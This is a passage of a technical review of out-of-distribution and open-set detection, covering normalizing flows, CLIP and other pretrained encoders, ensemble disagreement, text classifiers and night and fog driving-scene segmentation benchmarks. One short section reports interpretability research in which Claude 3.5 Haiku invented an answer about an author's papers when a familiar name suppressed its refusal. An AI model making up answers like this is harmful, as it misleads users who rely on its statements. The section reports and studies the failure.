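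Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the problem to what flows learn. In their example, a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Many flows use coupling layers, which hide part of the image and transform it using the visible part. Such a layer can raise the likelihood by using correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in almost all images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the flows learned these local correlations, along with general transformations not specific to the training images.

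A simpler model shows how this can favour unfamiliar images. Suppose a model predicts each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image from its neighbours, and treats the errors as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, which matches the training images. On smoother images, where the typical error is only 0.05, the average log-likelihood is higher by 0.375 per value, or 1,152 for the whole image, which makes the smoother image about 10^500 times as likely. A plain grey square, which the model predicts without error, scores higher still. The model has learned how neighbouring values are related in photographs, but it has no information about what the photographs show.

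The same model would correctly flag images rougher than its training data, since it would give them a lower likelihood. A good result on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence that a likelihood detector detects new content. Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar datasets would be a useful check, because a detector that only measures smoothness should succeed in one direction and fail in the other.

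Kirichenko and colleagues show that the architecture at least partly determines how well a flow detects unfamiliar images. Detection improved when they changed the coupling layers to push the flow towards the meaningful structure of the training images. They also found that the properties that help a flow generate realistic images can make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning describe a similar trade-off for priors.

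In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) added an attention mechanism to a flow. They trained it without unfamiliar images and report state-of-the-art detection in a range of tests. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) likewise argues that flows need an inductive bias towards the content of an image, and tests the changes that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed on a harder set of unknown classes.

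Architecture can't be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues' example with two normal distributions showed that even the exact density of the familiar data is not the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A flow that had learned the distribution of CIFAR-10 perfectly might still give a plain grey square a higher density than a typical photograph.

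## Experiments on models pretrained on very large data

Researchers trained most of the networks discussed so far only on the kind of data they later used to test them. Many engineers instead start with an encoder that someone else has already trained on millions of examples. An encoder is a network that turns an image or text into a list of features. The engineers then add a small classifier for the classes they need.

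Pretraining on very large data complicates the idea of an unknown class. Suppose a car company takes an encoder pretrained on internet photographs, thousands of which show mattresses, and trains a classifier on top of it for cars, trucks and pedestrians. Mattresses have no label in the company's training set, so they are still an unknown class. But the encoder may have learned features that distinguish mattresses from vans, and a detector could use them. The encoder would be less likely to have learned such features if the pretraining data had contained no mattresses.

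### Pretrained transformers

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed early on how much pretraining can help with unknown classes that resemble known ones. They used vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They started with models already trained to classify ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained them further on CIFAR-100. Using Mahalanobis distance, the best model separated the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier result. The researchers also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 0.96.

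AUROC depended on the architecture and the use of labels in pretraining, as well as on the pretraining images. A large convolutional network pretrained on the same collection was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 than one of the transformers (91.6 against 91.0 percent), but its AUROC was only 0.90, against 0.96 for the transformer. A transformer pretrained without labels reached an AUROC of 0.89, while one pretrained with labels reached 0.93, even though the researchers had stopped its later training early to make the two about equally accurate.

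ImageNet-21k contains airplanes, dogs, frogs and trucks, so the encoder had already learned about the classes treated as unknown. A second experiment, with bacterial DNA, comes closer to testing new classes. The ten known classes were bacteria discovered before 2011, and the 60 unknown classes in the test were bacteria discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters in DNA sequences from the known classes and from 60 others discovered between those dates, then trained it to classify the ten known classes. Its AUROC for detecting unknown classes was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for an earlier convolutional network.

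Pretraining can therefore help even when the pretraining data lacks the unknown classes, although the change of architecture may explain part of the gain. The result is far below the 0.96 for photographs, but the two tasks differ too much to attribute the gap solely to exposure to the unknown classes during pretraining.

### Frozen encoders

In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) compared ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny and CLIP as image encoders, keeping their weights fixed. They trained only a linear classifier on top of each encoder, using six CIFAR-10 classes, and held out frogs, horses, ships and trucks. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are convolutional networks, and the ResNet was pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP is a transformer pretrained to match photographs from the internet with their captions.

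The values in the table are AUROCs. The energy score is based on log Σ exp(z_k), which is close to the largest logit when one class dominates. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the five closest training images in feature space.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
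| Nearest neighbours | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

CLIP did best with every score, and the choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of score. With a threshold that rejected 95 percent of unknown images, CLIP with the energy score accepted 62 percent of known images, while neither of the other encoders accepted more than 16 percent.

ImageNet also contains frogs, horses, ships and trucks, yet the ResNet's distance scores were close to chance, so including a class in pretraining is evidently not enough to make it detectable. However, Bhatti and colleagues describe the ResNet's input as 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than the images such networks are usually trained on, so its features may have been unusually poor. The encoders also differ in architecture, training data and training task. The study was a class project and used only one split of the classes. Vaze and colleagues' thoroughly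 trained networks averaged 0.936 on six-class splits of CIFAR-10, so a frozen general-purpose encoder is not necessarily better than a well-trained specialised network.

### Classifying by name

A vision-language model such as CLIP can also classify images without extra training. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and pretraining places a photograph and its caption close together in a shared feature space. To classify an image, a user supplies a list of class names. The model encodes a phrase for each name, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose phrase is most similar to the image in that space.

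Suppose a picture of a horse has a similarity of 0.28 to "horse", 0.22 to "dog" and 0.19 to "cat", and the model multiplies these by 100 before applying softmax. If all three names are on the list, "horse" gets a probability of 0.997. If the list contains only "dog" and "cat", "dog" gets 0.95. The encoder represents the image identically both times, so the confident mistake comes entirely from the list. An open vocabulary lets users add any name, but the probabilities still add up to one over the names they supply.

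Fort and colleagues measured how much the missing names matter. With only the CIFAR-100 class names on the list, CLIP separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.69. When they added the ten CIFAR-10 names and scored each image by the total probability of the original 100 names, the AUROC rose to 0.95. For house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 0.93 to nearly 1. So CLIP had features for the unknown classes, but the researchers had to name those classes to make full use of them. In a deployed system, engineers could do this only for classes they had anticipated.

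### Removing the right name

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six vision-language classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Each model classified every image twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second pass was wrong. The researchers checked whether the models' uncertainty separated these wrong answers from the correct ones in the first pass.

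The same images appear in both passes, so differences in background or image quality can't raise a score. The test is also hard because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so many similar names remain when the right breed is missing.

Each model's best score gave an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.85. At a threshold that kept 95 percent of the correct answers, only 46 to 58 percent of accepted answers were correct. For CLIP, about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong answers were accepted. At a threshold where 95 percent of accepted answers were correct, no model kept more than about 11 percent of its correct answers. These percentages depend on the mix of images and would be better if a smaller share came from unknown classes.

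Softmax probability and entropy worked better than raw similarity. Raw similarity is the closest equivalent of the largest logit, which had beaten softmax in most of Vaze and colleagues' tests. One possible reason for the difference is that cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vectors, and that length carried much of the useful signal in their CIFAR-10 networks.

Miller and colleagues also tried giving the models a way to answer "none of these". They added hundreds of meaningless names, such as "braxl", and rejected any image that was closest to one of them. They tried random vectors in the shared feature space as well. The table's last column gives the share of accepted answers that were correct when the threshold kept 95 percent of the remaining correct answers.

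| Model | Added to the list | Accuracy with all names | Wrong answers without the right name | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | nothing | 62.1% | 50,000 | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 57.3% | 35,092 | 49.8% |
| ImageBind | nothing | 76.8% | 50,000 | 52.8% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 68.4% | 22,872 | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | nothing | 75.7% | 50,000 | 52.1% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random words | 69.0% | 26,110 | 60.2% |
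| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 21.1% | 2,258 | 83.9% |

Adding random words more than halved ImageBind's wrong answers, but the model also assigned those words to about 4,000 images that it had previously classified correctly. CLIP's share of correct answers hardly improved. In some models, the added words mainly removed mistakes that already had high uncertainty, which an uncertainty threshold would have removed anyway. Random vectors made SigLIP reject nearly every image.

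The researchers also tried extending the list with real nouns related to the ImageNet classes, but both accuracy and the detection of unknown classes got worse. Fort and colleagues had the advantage of adding exactly the names the test required.

Object detectors, which also have to locate each object, had even more trouble. Researchers tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 photographs containing 80 labelled classes. For each image, they removed the names of all labelled objects in it from the list of classes to detect. The detectors still averaged about 20 to 300 detections per image, although most had a built-in "background" option. With a threshold that kept 95 percent of correct detections, at most 22 percent of the accepted detections were correct.

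### When large models agree

Better features do not guarantee that an ensemble will disagree about an unfamiliar input. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that this disagreement may shrink as models grow, an effect he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse.

His explanation starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose that on an unfamiliar image, half of all trained networks give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The mutual information among individual networks is 0.92 bit. If each prediction is instead the average of a random group of 100 networks, nearly all the averages will be close to 0.5, and the mutual information among groups is about 0.007 bit.

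The networks still disagree as much as before, but the disagreement is now inside the groups:

mutual information among all networks = mutual information between groups + average mutual information within groups

Total entropy is still 1 bit. A user who saw only the group averages would therefore count almost all of the uncertainty as aleatoric.

Kirsch proposes that a wide network works like one of these groups. Its layers add up the contributions of many units, which may average out differences between its parts before they reach the output. He relates this to a theory in which infinitely wide networks trained from different starting weights converge to the same function, but calls the connection speculative. Width does not remove uncertainty in every setting, since the infinitely wide Bayesian networks that Henning and colleagues studied still had substantial uncertainty in some regions.

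Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers fell, and the AUROC for detecting them slowly declined. Part of the fall in mutual information may come from having fewer groups to compare. Groups of twelve leave only two, and two samples show on average only half the variance of the population they come from.

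For single wide networks, the evidence is more mixed. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks of various widths on MNIST digits. Wider networks had lower mutual information on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for separating clothing from digits still improved slightly, which is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But a threshold chosen for narrow networks could miss most clothing images with wide ones.

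*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), by Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath, had already reported the decline without explaining it. According to Kirsch, they found that the decline seriously harmed detection for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but not for those trained on MNIST.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement. He extracted ten smaller networks from one wide MNIST network by learning which weights to keep and rewarding differences between the ten. Their mutual information nearly matched that of an ensemble of separately trained wide networks, but their total entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's softmax entropy. The procedure also searches for parts that disagree, so finding them does not show that the original network was averaging over them. Kirsch acknowledges that his results are consistent with the proposed mechanism but do not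 prove it.

His tests on pretrained vision models also gave mixed results. These networks normally average their features over all parts of an image before choosing a class. He removed this step and treated the predictions for each part as an ensemble. For the ResNet models, rejecting images with high mutual information left more accurate predictions than rejecting those with high entropy under the original network, but calibration was worse. Temperature scaling removed much of the advantage.

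### Disagreement in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the trend in much larger models. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is the negative log probability it gave to what actually came next. Some of this loss is irreducible because several continuations are possible. The rest has two parts:

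average reducible loss of a member = loss that combining the members removes + reducible loss of the combined ensemble

If the members of an ensemble have an average loss of 1.00, the ensemble has a loss of 0.97 and the irreducible loss is 0.80, then combining the members removes 0.03 of the 0.20 that better models could remove. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this 0.03 visible because it comes from disagreement among the members. The other 0.17 is invisible and includes errors that all the members share, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

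Both parts fell as models grew, but at different rates. In one family of models, the visible part (disagreement) shrank with the number of parameters N in proportion to N^−0.152, and the invisible part in proportion to N^−0.256. A model with ten times as many parameters would have about 30 percent less disagreement and about 45 percent less invisible error. Mutual information declined at a similarly slow rate.

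This supports the claim that disagreement shrinks with size, but it makes "collapse" seem too strong a word for these models. Even as it shrank, disagreement accounted for a growing share of the reducible loss. It was also higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, as one would hope under distribution shift. The study concerns predicting the next piece of text, so it does not establish how well disagreement would reveal an unknown class.

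Ensemble members also disagreed less when they had more of their training in common. Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so engineers often make variants of one pretrained model instead. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles of these variants are much less diverse.

Size cannot be the only reason ensemble members agree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in standard graph neural networks. Under covariate shift, the networks' errors grew but the ensemble members still agreed, and combining them improved the log loss by less than 3 percent. In the *probly* comparison, however, disagreement among ResNet-50s still helped with far unknown classes.

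### Names that seem familiar

A language model may encounter an unfamiliar name instead of an unfamiliar object. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a circuit in the company's Claude model makes it decline to answer by default. When a question mentions something Claude has information about, other internal features suppress this circuit, and Claude answers.

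The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the relevant facts. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model invents an answer. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for an author's name and made up an answer about which papers the author had written. By changing the activity of the features directly, the researchers could also make the model answer as though it had information it lacked, or decline when it had the information. These interventions are stronger evidence that the features play a causal role than a correlation would be.

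This failure resembles the one that the familiarity hypothesis predicts for image classifiers. A language model can fail to detect that it lacks a fact when the name is familiar, much as a classifier can fail to detect a new class that shares features with known ones. But the researchers selected cases where their method worked, so the findings do not show how many invented answers arise this way.

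### Open-set text classification

Text classifiers also have to reject inputs that belong to none of their known classes. A bank's chatbot may receive a request it can't handle, or a program that identifies authors may receive a text by someone new. In *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) tested whether uncertainty can predict such systems' mistakes, including wrongly rejected texts.

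Their system uses a frozen language encoder, BERT, and compares each text's features with the centre of each known class. One uncertainty score, GalUE, measures how ambiguous a text's position is among the classes. Another, SCF, estimates how uncertain the position itself is, for example because the wording is vague. Their preferred method, HolUE, combines both using a small network trained to recognise mistakes.

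The researchers removed the most uncertain texts first and measured how quickly performance improved. A result of 1 means removing texts by uncertainty score eliminates mistakes as efficiently as possible, and 0 means it does no better than random removal. The table gives results at a threshold where the system wrongly accepts 20 percent of unknown texts.

| Data | Distance from threshold | SCF | GalUE | HolUE |
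|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| AGNews articles | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DBPedia articles | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Authors | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

HolUE was best on four of the five datasets at this threshold. The reported improvements of up to 365 percent are relative to SCF, which was often the weakest alternative. The three topic datasets also appear to use the same unknown topics for tuning and testing, which would favour a method that learns from past mistakes. The authors in the final test were all new, and HolUE's gain over GalUE there was only 0.08.

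Erlygin and Zaytsev focus on aleatoric uncertainty, so their results mainly concern which answers to pass to a person. The results do not show that the system detects when it lacks training data.

### Undisclosed training data

The DBPedia articles come from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining data, so the unknown topics in that test were missing only from the list of classes. For many other models, only the developer can check whether an unknown class appeared in the pretraining data. OpenAI has not published the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, for example, so a test with CLIP can show what happens when a class is missing from the list, but not whether the class was also missing from pretraining.

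Dates can help researchers choose test data that a model has not seen in training. Bacteria discovered after 2016 could not have been labelled as such in earlier data, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with what their models had already processed. But a new web page may repeat old text, and dates are less useful for objects that fall onto roads, since most of these are not new kinds of object.

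The study used models that anyone can download, including Qwen3. Outside researchers can't easily repeat it on a commercial model if the developer offers access to only one trained version and doesn't reveal its probabilities.

Even when the pretraining data is public, researchers may not be able to tell whether a class is new to the encoder. Searching the captions for "mattress" would miss a photograph captioned "my new bedroom", even though the encoder could have learned from the mattress in it.

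## Tests on recorded driving scenes: night, fog and unexpected objects

On a real road, night changes many properties of an image at once. To measure the combined effect, researchers take a network trained on clear daytime scenes and test it on recordings made at night or in bad weather. In most of these tests, the network performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel a class such as road, sky or person.

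The usual training set is Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in daylight and clear weather, labeled with 19 classes. Models are usually scored by mean intersection over union (mean IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

### The same street by day and by night

People also struggle to read night images, which makes the labels unreliable. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019) report in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* that about 70 percent of the 345 finely labelled night images in BDD100K, a large driving dataset, have severe labelling errors, such as sky labelled as building. They therefore built a new dataset, Dark Zurich, by driving the same routes through Zurich several times in one day, from daylight through twilight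 to night. They used GPS to pair each night image with the daytime image from the nearest position.

The annotators first saw only the night image and marked the regions they could identify without doubt. Everything else counted as unreadable. They then used a daytime image of the same place to label as much of the unreadable area as they could. For example, a black patch beside the road might turn out to be a hedge. In the 151 test images, 57 million of the 272 million labelled pixels, or 21 percent, were unreadable at night.

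RefineNet, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, had a mean IoU of 28.5 percent on these Zurich images, and another network, DeepLabv2, had 28.8 percent. Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ACDC* that DeepLabv2 reaches 65.1 percent on Cityscapes validation images. But the Zurich images come from a different camera and city, so darkness can't explain the whole drop.

Brightening night images before feeding them to the network does not help. In *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020), an extended version of the 2019 paper, RefineNet's score fell from 28.5 to 23.0 percent with a standard contrast adjustment, to 22.4 and 17.9 percent with two learned brightening methods, and to 7.2 percent with a generative network that restyled night images as day. According to the paper, this is because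 the processed images still don't resemble the daytime images the network was trained on. Processing may make the images clearer to a person but even less like the training images.

### A score that allows for unreadable regions

Ordinary IoU requires a class for every labelled pixel, including those that people can't read. Sakaridis and colleagues wanted to give a network credit for declining to label such pixels. Their uncertainty-aware score, UIoU, treats any pixel whose top softmax probability is below a chosen threshold as rejected. For each class,

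UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

The letters stand for numbers of pixels:

- TP (true positives): pixels of the class that the network labels correctly
- TI (true invalid): unreadable pixels of the class that the network rejects
- FP (false positives): pixels of other classes that the network assigns to this class
- FN (false negatives): pixels of the class that the network assigns to another class
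- FI (false invalid): readable pixels of the class that the network rejects

Suppose an image contains 100 pixels of pavement, and people can't tell what 30 of them show. The table shows what might happen with no threshold, with a moderate one, and with one so high that the network rejects every pixel.

| | No threshold | Moderate threshold | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 66 | 55 | 0 |
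| TI | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| FP | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| FN | 34 | 15 | 0 |
| FI | 0 | 5 | 70 |
| UIoU | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

With the moderate threshold, the network rejects 25 unreadable pixels and only five readable ones, so its score rises. Without a threshold, UIoU equals ordinary IoU.

For all three networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested, the best threshold gave a mean UIoU about three percentage points above the mean IoU. The networks must therefore have been somewhat less confident where people could not read the image. But the researchers found the best threshold using the test labels, which a car on the road does not have.

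UIoU mainly rewards aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a network trained on daytime images would label a black but readable night sky as a building. Its uncertainty about the sky should be epistemic, since training on night images would correct the mistake. If the network rejects those pixels, the building class has fewer false positives, but the sky class's score does not improve, because rejecting a readable pixel lowers that score as much as mislabeling it.

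### Fog, night, rain and snow

ACDC, short for Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, extends the approach to four conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of driving in Switzerland and kept only the stretches with intense fog, darkness, rain or snow. Each recording has just one condition, so the foggy scenes are in daylight without rain. The researchers also drove every route in clear daylight and matched the two drives by GPS. They selected about 1,000 images per condition, and annotators took an average of 3.3 hours to label each image. The training and test images come from different places.

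Sakaridis and colleagues later also labelled some of the clear images, which lets researchers estimate how much of a network's drop in score comes from adverse conditions. DeepLabv2 scored 65.1 percent on Cityscapes, 51.7 percent on the clear ACDC images and 38.0 percent on the adverse ones. It lost about 13 percentage points from the change of camera and country, and another 14 from the adverse conditions. SegFormer, a more recent network based on a transformer, scored 68.4 percent on the clear images and 56.8 percent on the adverse ones.

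The clear test set has 500 images and the adverse one 2,000, so the scenes being compared differ somewhat. The camera was also outside the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the glass may have caused some of the loss in those three conditions.

The next table gives the mean IoU in percent for three networks, each trained either on Cityscapes or on the adverse ACDC training images.

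| Network | Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | Cityscapes | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| DeepLabv2 | ACDC | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

Night was the hardest condition for every network, even after training on night images. HRNet performed best of the three when trained on adverse images, but worst at night when trained without them. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that it has enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes. When they trained HRNet on both datasets, it scored 74.8 percent on ACDC, about the same as when trained on ACDC alone. So the architecture can handle night scenes, but training on daylight data alone did not teach it to. As in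 the experiments with the light-invariant layer, good results by day did not reliably predict good results at night.

### Unfamiliar or unreadable

Darkness makes a scene look unfamiliar, and it also destroys information. More night data can correct the first problem but not the second.

Errors on the night sky come mostly from its unfamiliar appearance. DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes had an IoU of 2.9 percent for the sky at night, which rose to 75.3 percent after training on 400 labelled night images. The IoU for people rose only from 44.1 to 47.9 percent. Mean IoU gives both classes the same weight, so a large gain in it at night can come mainly from classes that matter little for avoiding a collision.

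Training on rainy daytime images can also improve a model's performance at night. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 percent at night when trained on Cityscapes, 59.2 percent when trained on ACDC's night images, and 46.0 percent when trained only on ACDC's rainy daytime images. The rainy images come from the same camera and country as the night images, and wet roads may share some reflections with roads under street lamps. Part of the low score after training on Cityscapes is therefore due to differences other than darkness between Cityscapes and the night images.

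Sakaridis and colleagues estimated the effect of lost information using a version of UIoU averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They compared three sources of confidence: full confidence everywhere, the network's own softmax probability, and the annotators' marks, with no confidence for unreadable pixels and full confidence for the rest. The table shows the results in percent for DeepLabv3+, trained separately for each condition.

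| Condition | Full confidence everywhere | Softmax confidence | Annotators' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.7 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| Night | 59.2 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 73.5 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| Snow | 70.5 | 67.9 | 72.0 |

The annotators' marks raised the score by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog, and 1.5 in rain and snow. A network that identifies unreadable regions could therefore help most at night. In all four conditions, softmax confidence scored lower than assigning full confidence everywhere, though only by 0.1 points at night. A method trained on examples to predict the unreadable regions also scored lower, at 52.0 percent against 53.0 for full confidence everywhere.

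This result need not contradict the gain of three points on Dark Zurich, because that gain was for the single best threshold, while this score is an average over all thresholds, including very strict ones. At a threshold of 0.99, a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.95 counts as a false rejection. The network's confidence values may therefore rank pixels reasonably well but be unsuitable for this score.

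"Unreadable" here means unreadable to a person looking at one image from a particular camera. A network might detect differences in pixel values too faint for people to see, or correctly predict that a black area between two kerbs is road. ACDC's camera stored only 256 brightness levels per colour. A more sensitive camera, or a sensor that doesn't need visible light, would preserve more information. The uncertainty about an unreadable region is therefore aleatoric only for a fixed set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point about adding features.

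### Adapting to the dark without night labels

Night images are easy to record but slow to label, so many researchers train networks on unlabelled ones. For Dark Zurich, Sakaridis and colleagues adapted RefineNet from day to twilight, then to night. They first trained it for twilight on Cityscapes images that a generative network had restyled to look like twilight, and on real daytime images that RefineNet had labelled itself. The resulting network labelled real twilight images, and the researchers corrected those labels with predictions for daytime images of the same places. They then trained the network for night on the twilight images with the corrected labels, and on Cityscapes images restyled to look like night.

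The method raised the mean IoU on Dark Zurich from 28.5 to 42.0 percent without any human labels for night images. An improved version reached 42.5 percent. In the extended paper, training directly for night reached only 33.6 percent, while training with the intermediate step reached 38.2 percent even before the corrections from daytime images.

A car could also use earlier daytime drives while it is on the road. Combining the network's night predictions with daytime predictions for the same place raised its score further, from 42.5 to 44.1 percent. Buildings and pavements stay where they were, but a mattress that fell off a truck after dusk is missing from the daytime image. The method therefore gives the daytime prediction less weight where the two disagree about something that can move.

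On ACDC, some adapted networks now do better than networks trained on labelled adverse images. MIC, which learns from labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled adverse ones, reached 70.4 percent with a SegFormer network. A SegFormer trained on 1,600 labelled adverse images reached 67.8 percent. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to the inductive biases that such methods add. The comparison isn't quite equal, because MIC also learned from the Cityscapes labels. However, adding those labels to HRNet's training didn't improve its results on ACDC.

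Large pretrained encoders have since raised the scores further. HyperAI's *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc*, an undated list of published results, ranks SoRA first at 78.8 percent and Rein second at 77.6 percent. Both are domain generalisation methods, which aim to work without training images from the new conditions. The best network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC's labels reached 78.4 percent, and the same design reached 85.2 percent on Cityscapes. Most of the average loss from unfamiliar appearance has therefore disappeared. However, the conditions may not have been new to these networks, since a collection of internet photographs large enough to pretrain such an encoder probably includes night streets.

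*ICM* (2026) combines the MIC approach with DINOv3, a large pretrained encoder, and reports a gain of more than 1.9 percentage points over earlier adaptation methods. *LiDSeg* (2026) aims for a network that needs little computation. Trained on ACDC's labels, it reached 75.07 percent, about the same as the much larger HRNet, but still did worst at night. These figures all measure accuracy. A network that is right about 78 percent of the combined area still has to indicate where it is wrong, and the ACDC results for softmax confidence are not encouraging.

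### Objects outside the label list

ACDC can't show how a network handles an unknown class, because its scores exclude objects outside the 19 classes. Other benchmarks use road scenes that contain such objects. The network or an added detector gives each pixel an anomaly score, which should be higher on the unknown object than on the rest of the scene.

Lost and Found, one of the older datasets, contains recordings of streets with small obstacles, such as lost cargo. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) uses some of these recordings and also pastes objects from other photographs into Cityscapes scenes. Pasting lets researchers put almost any object on a road without danger, but a detector may respond to traces of the editing. Real recordings don't have this problem, but they show fewer kinds of object, and some of those may belong to known classes.

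*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) separates two tasks. The targets in its anomaly track (100 images) are objects from any class the network did not learn, wherever they appear. The targets in its obstacle track (327 images) are all objects on the road, whether or not the network learned their class. The obstacle track is closer to what a driver needs, because a car has to avoid a bicycle lying in the lane even if the network learned the class "bicycle".

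Unknown objects usually cover a small part of the image, which makes AUROC misleading. Benchmarks therefore report average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object, and AP averages it as the threshold falls and the detector finds more of those pixels. If unknown objects cover 1 percent of the pixels, random scores have an AP of about 1 percent. Benchmarks also report FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough that it flags 95 percent of the unknown-object pixels.

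HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Road Anomaly* lists published results on Road Anomaly, a set of photographs of unusual objects on roads. The table gives some of these results in percent.

| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SML | 25.8 | 49.7 |
| SynBoost | 41.8 | 59.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.7 | 13.5 |
| cDNP | 85.6 | 9.8 |
| DOoD | 89.1 | 8.8 |
| RbA | 90.3 | 4.9 |

SML (Standardized Max Logits), the method closest to using an ordinary network's own confidence, takes the largest logit at each pixel and adjusts it for the typical range of that class. It did much worse than most of the methods built for the task. Among those methods, cDNP measures the distance to the nearest features from training, and RbA looks for regions that every known class rejects. The methods also differ in network and pretraining, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the gap.

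Confidence does badly partly because it is also low along the edges of familiar objects. Where a car meets the road, a network may recognise both but have low confidence about which one a pixel belongs to. If members of an ensemble draw the boundary in slightly different places, mutual information rises there too. A street scene has many such edges, which together can cover more pixels than a small unknown object.

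Suppose an image has a million pixels and 10,000 of them show a mattress. At the threshold that catches 9,500 mattress pixels, a detector with SML's FPR95 would also flag about 492,000 ordinary pixels, so only 2 percent of the flagged pixels would show the mattress. A detector with RbA's FPR95 would flag about 49,000 ordinary pixels, which raises that share to 16 percent. Even the better detector would need a higher threshold to reduce its false alarms, and it would then miss more of the mattress. SynBoost has a higher AP than SML but a worse FPR95, so the two measures can rank detectors differently.

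### Leaderboards and whole objects

The best methods now score well above 90 percent on both the anomaly and obstacle tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan, although collections of published results differ on the exact records. Wizwand's *SegmentMeIfYouCan* page lists a best AP of 96.3 percent on the anomaly track and 94.2 percent on the obstacle track. It also lists 89.3 percent for a version of Lost and Found without objects from known classes. Another page on the Wizwand site, which uses slightly different names, lists 93.75 percent for the anomaly track and 95.29 percent for the obstacle track.

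A detector can miss small objects and still have a high AP for pixels. If a scene contains a cow of 50,000 pixels and a brick of 200, a detector that finds only the cow catches 99.6 percent of the unknown pixels. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores each object separately, whatever its size. One of these measures, sIoU, averages the overlap between each object and the regions the detector flagged. The best sIoU values on the Wizwand page are only about 60 percent on both tracks.

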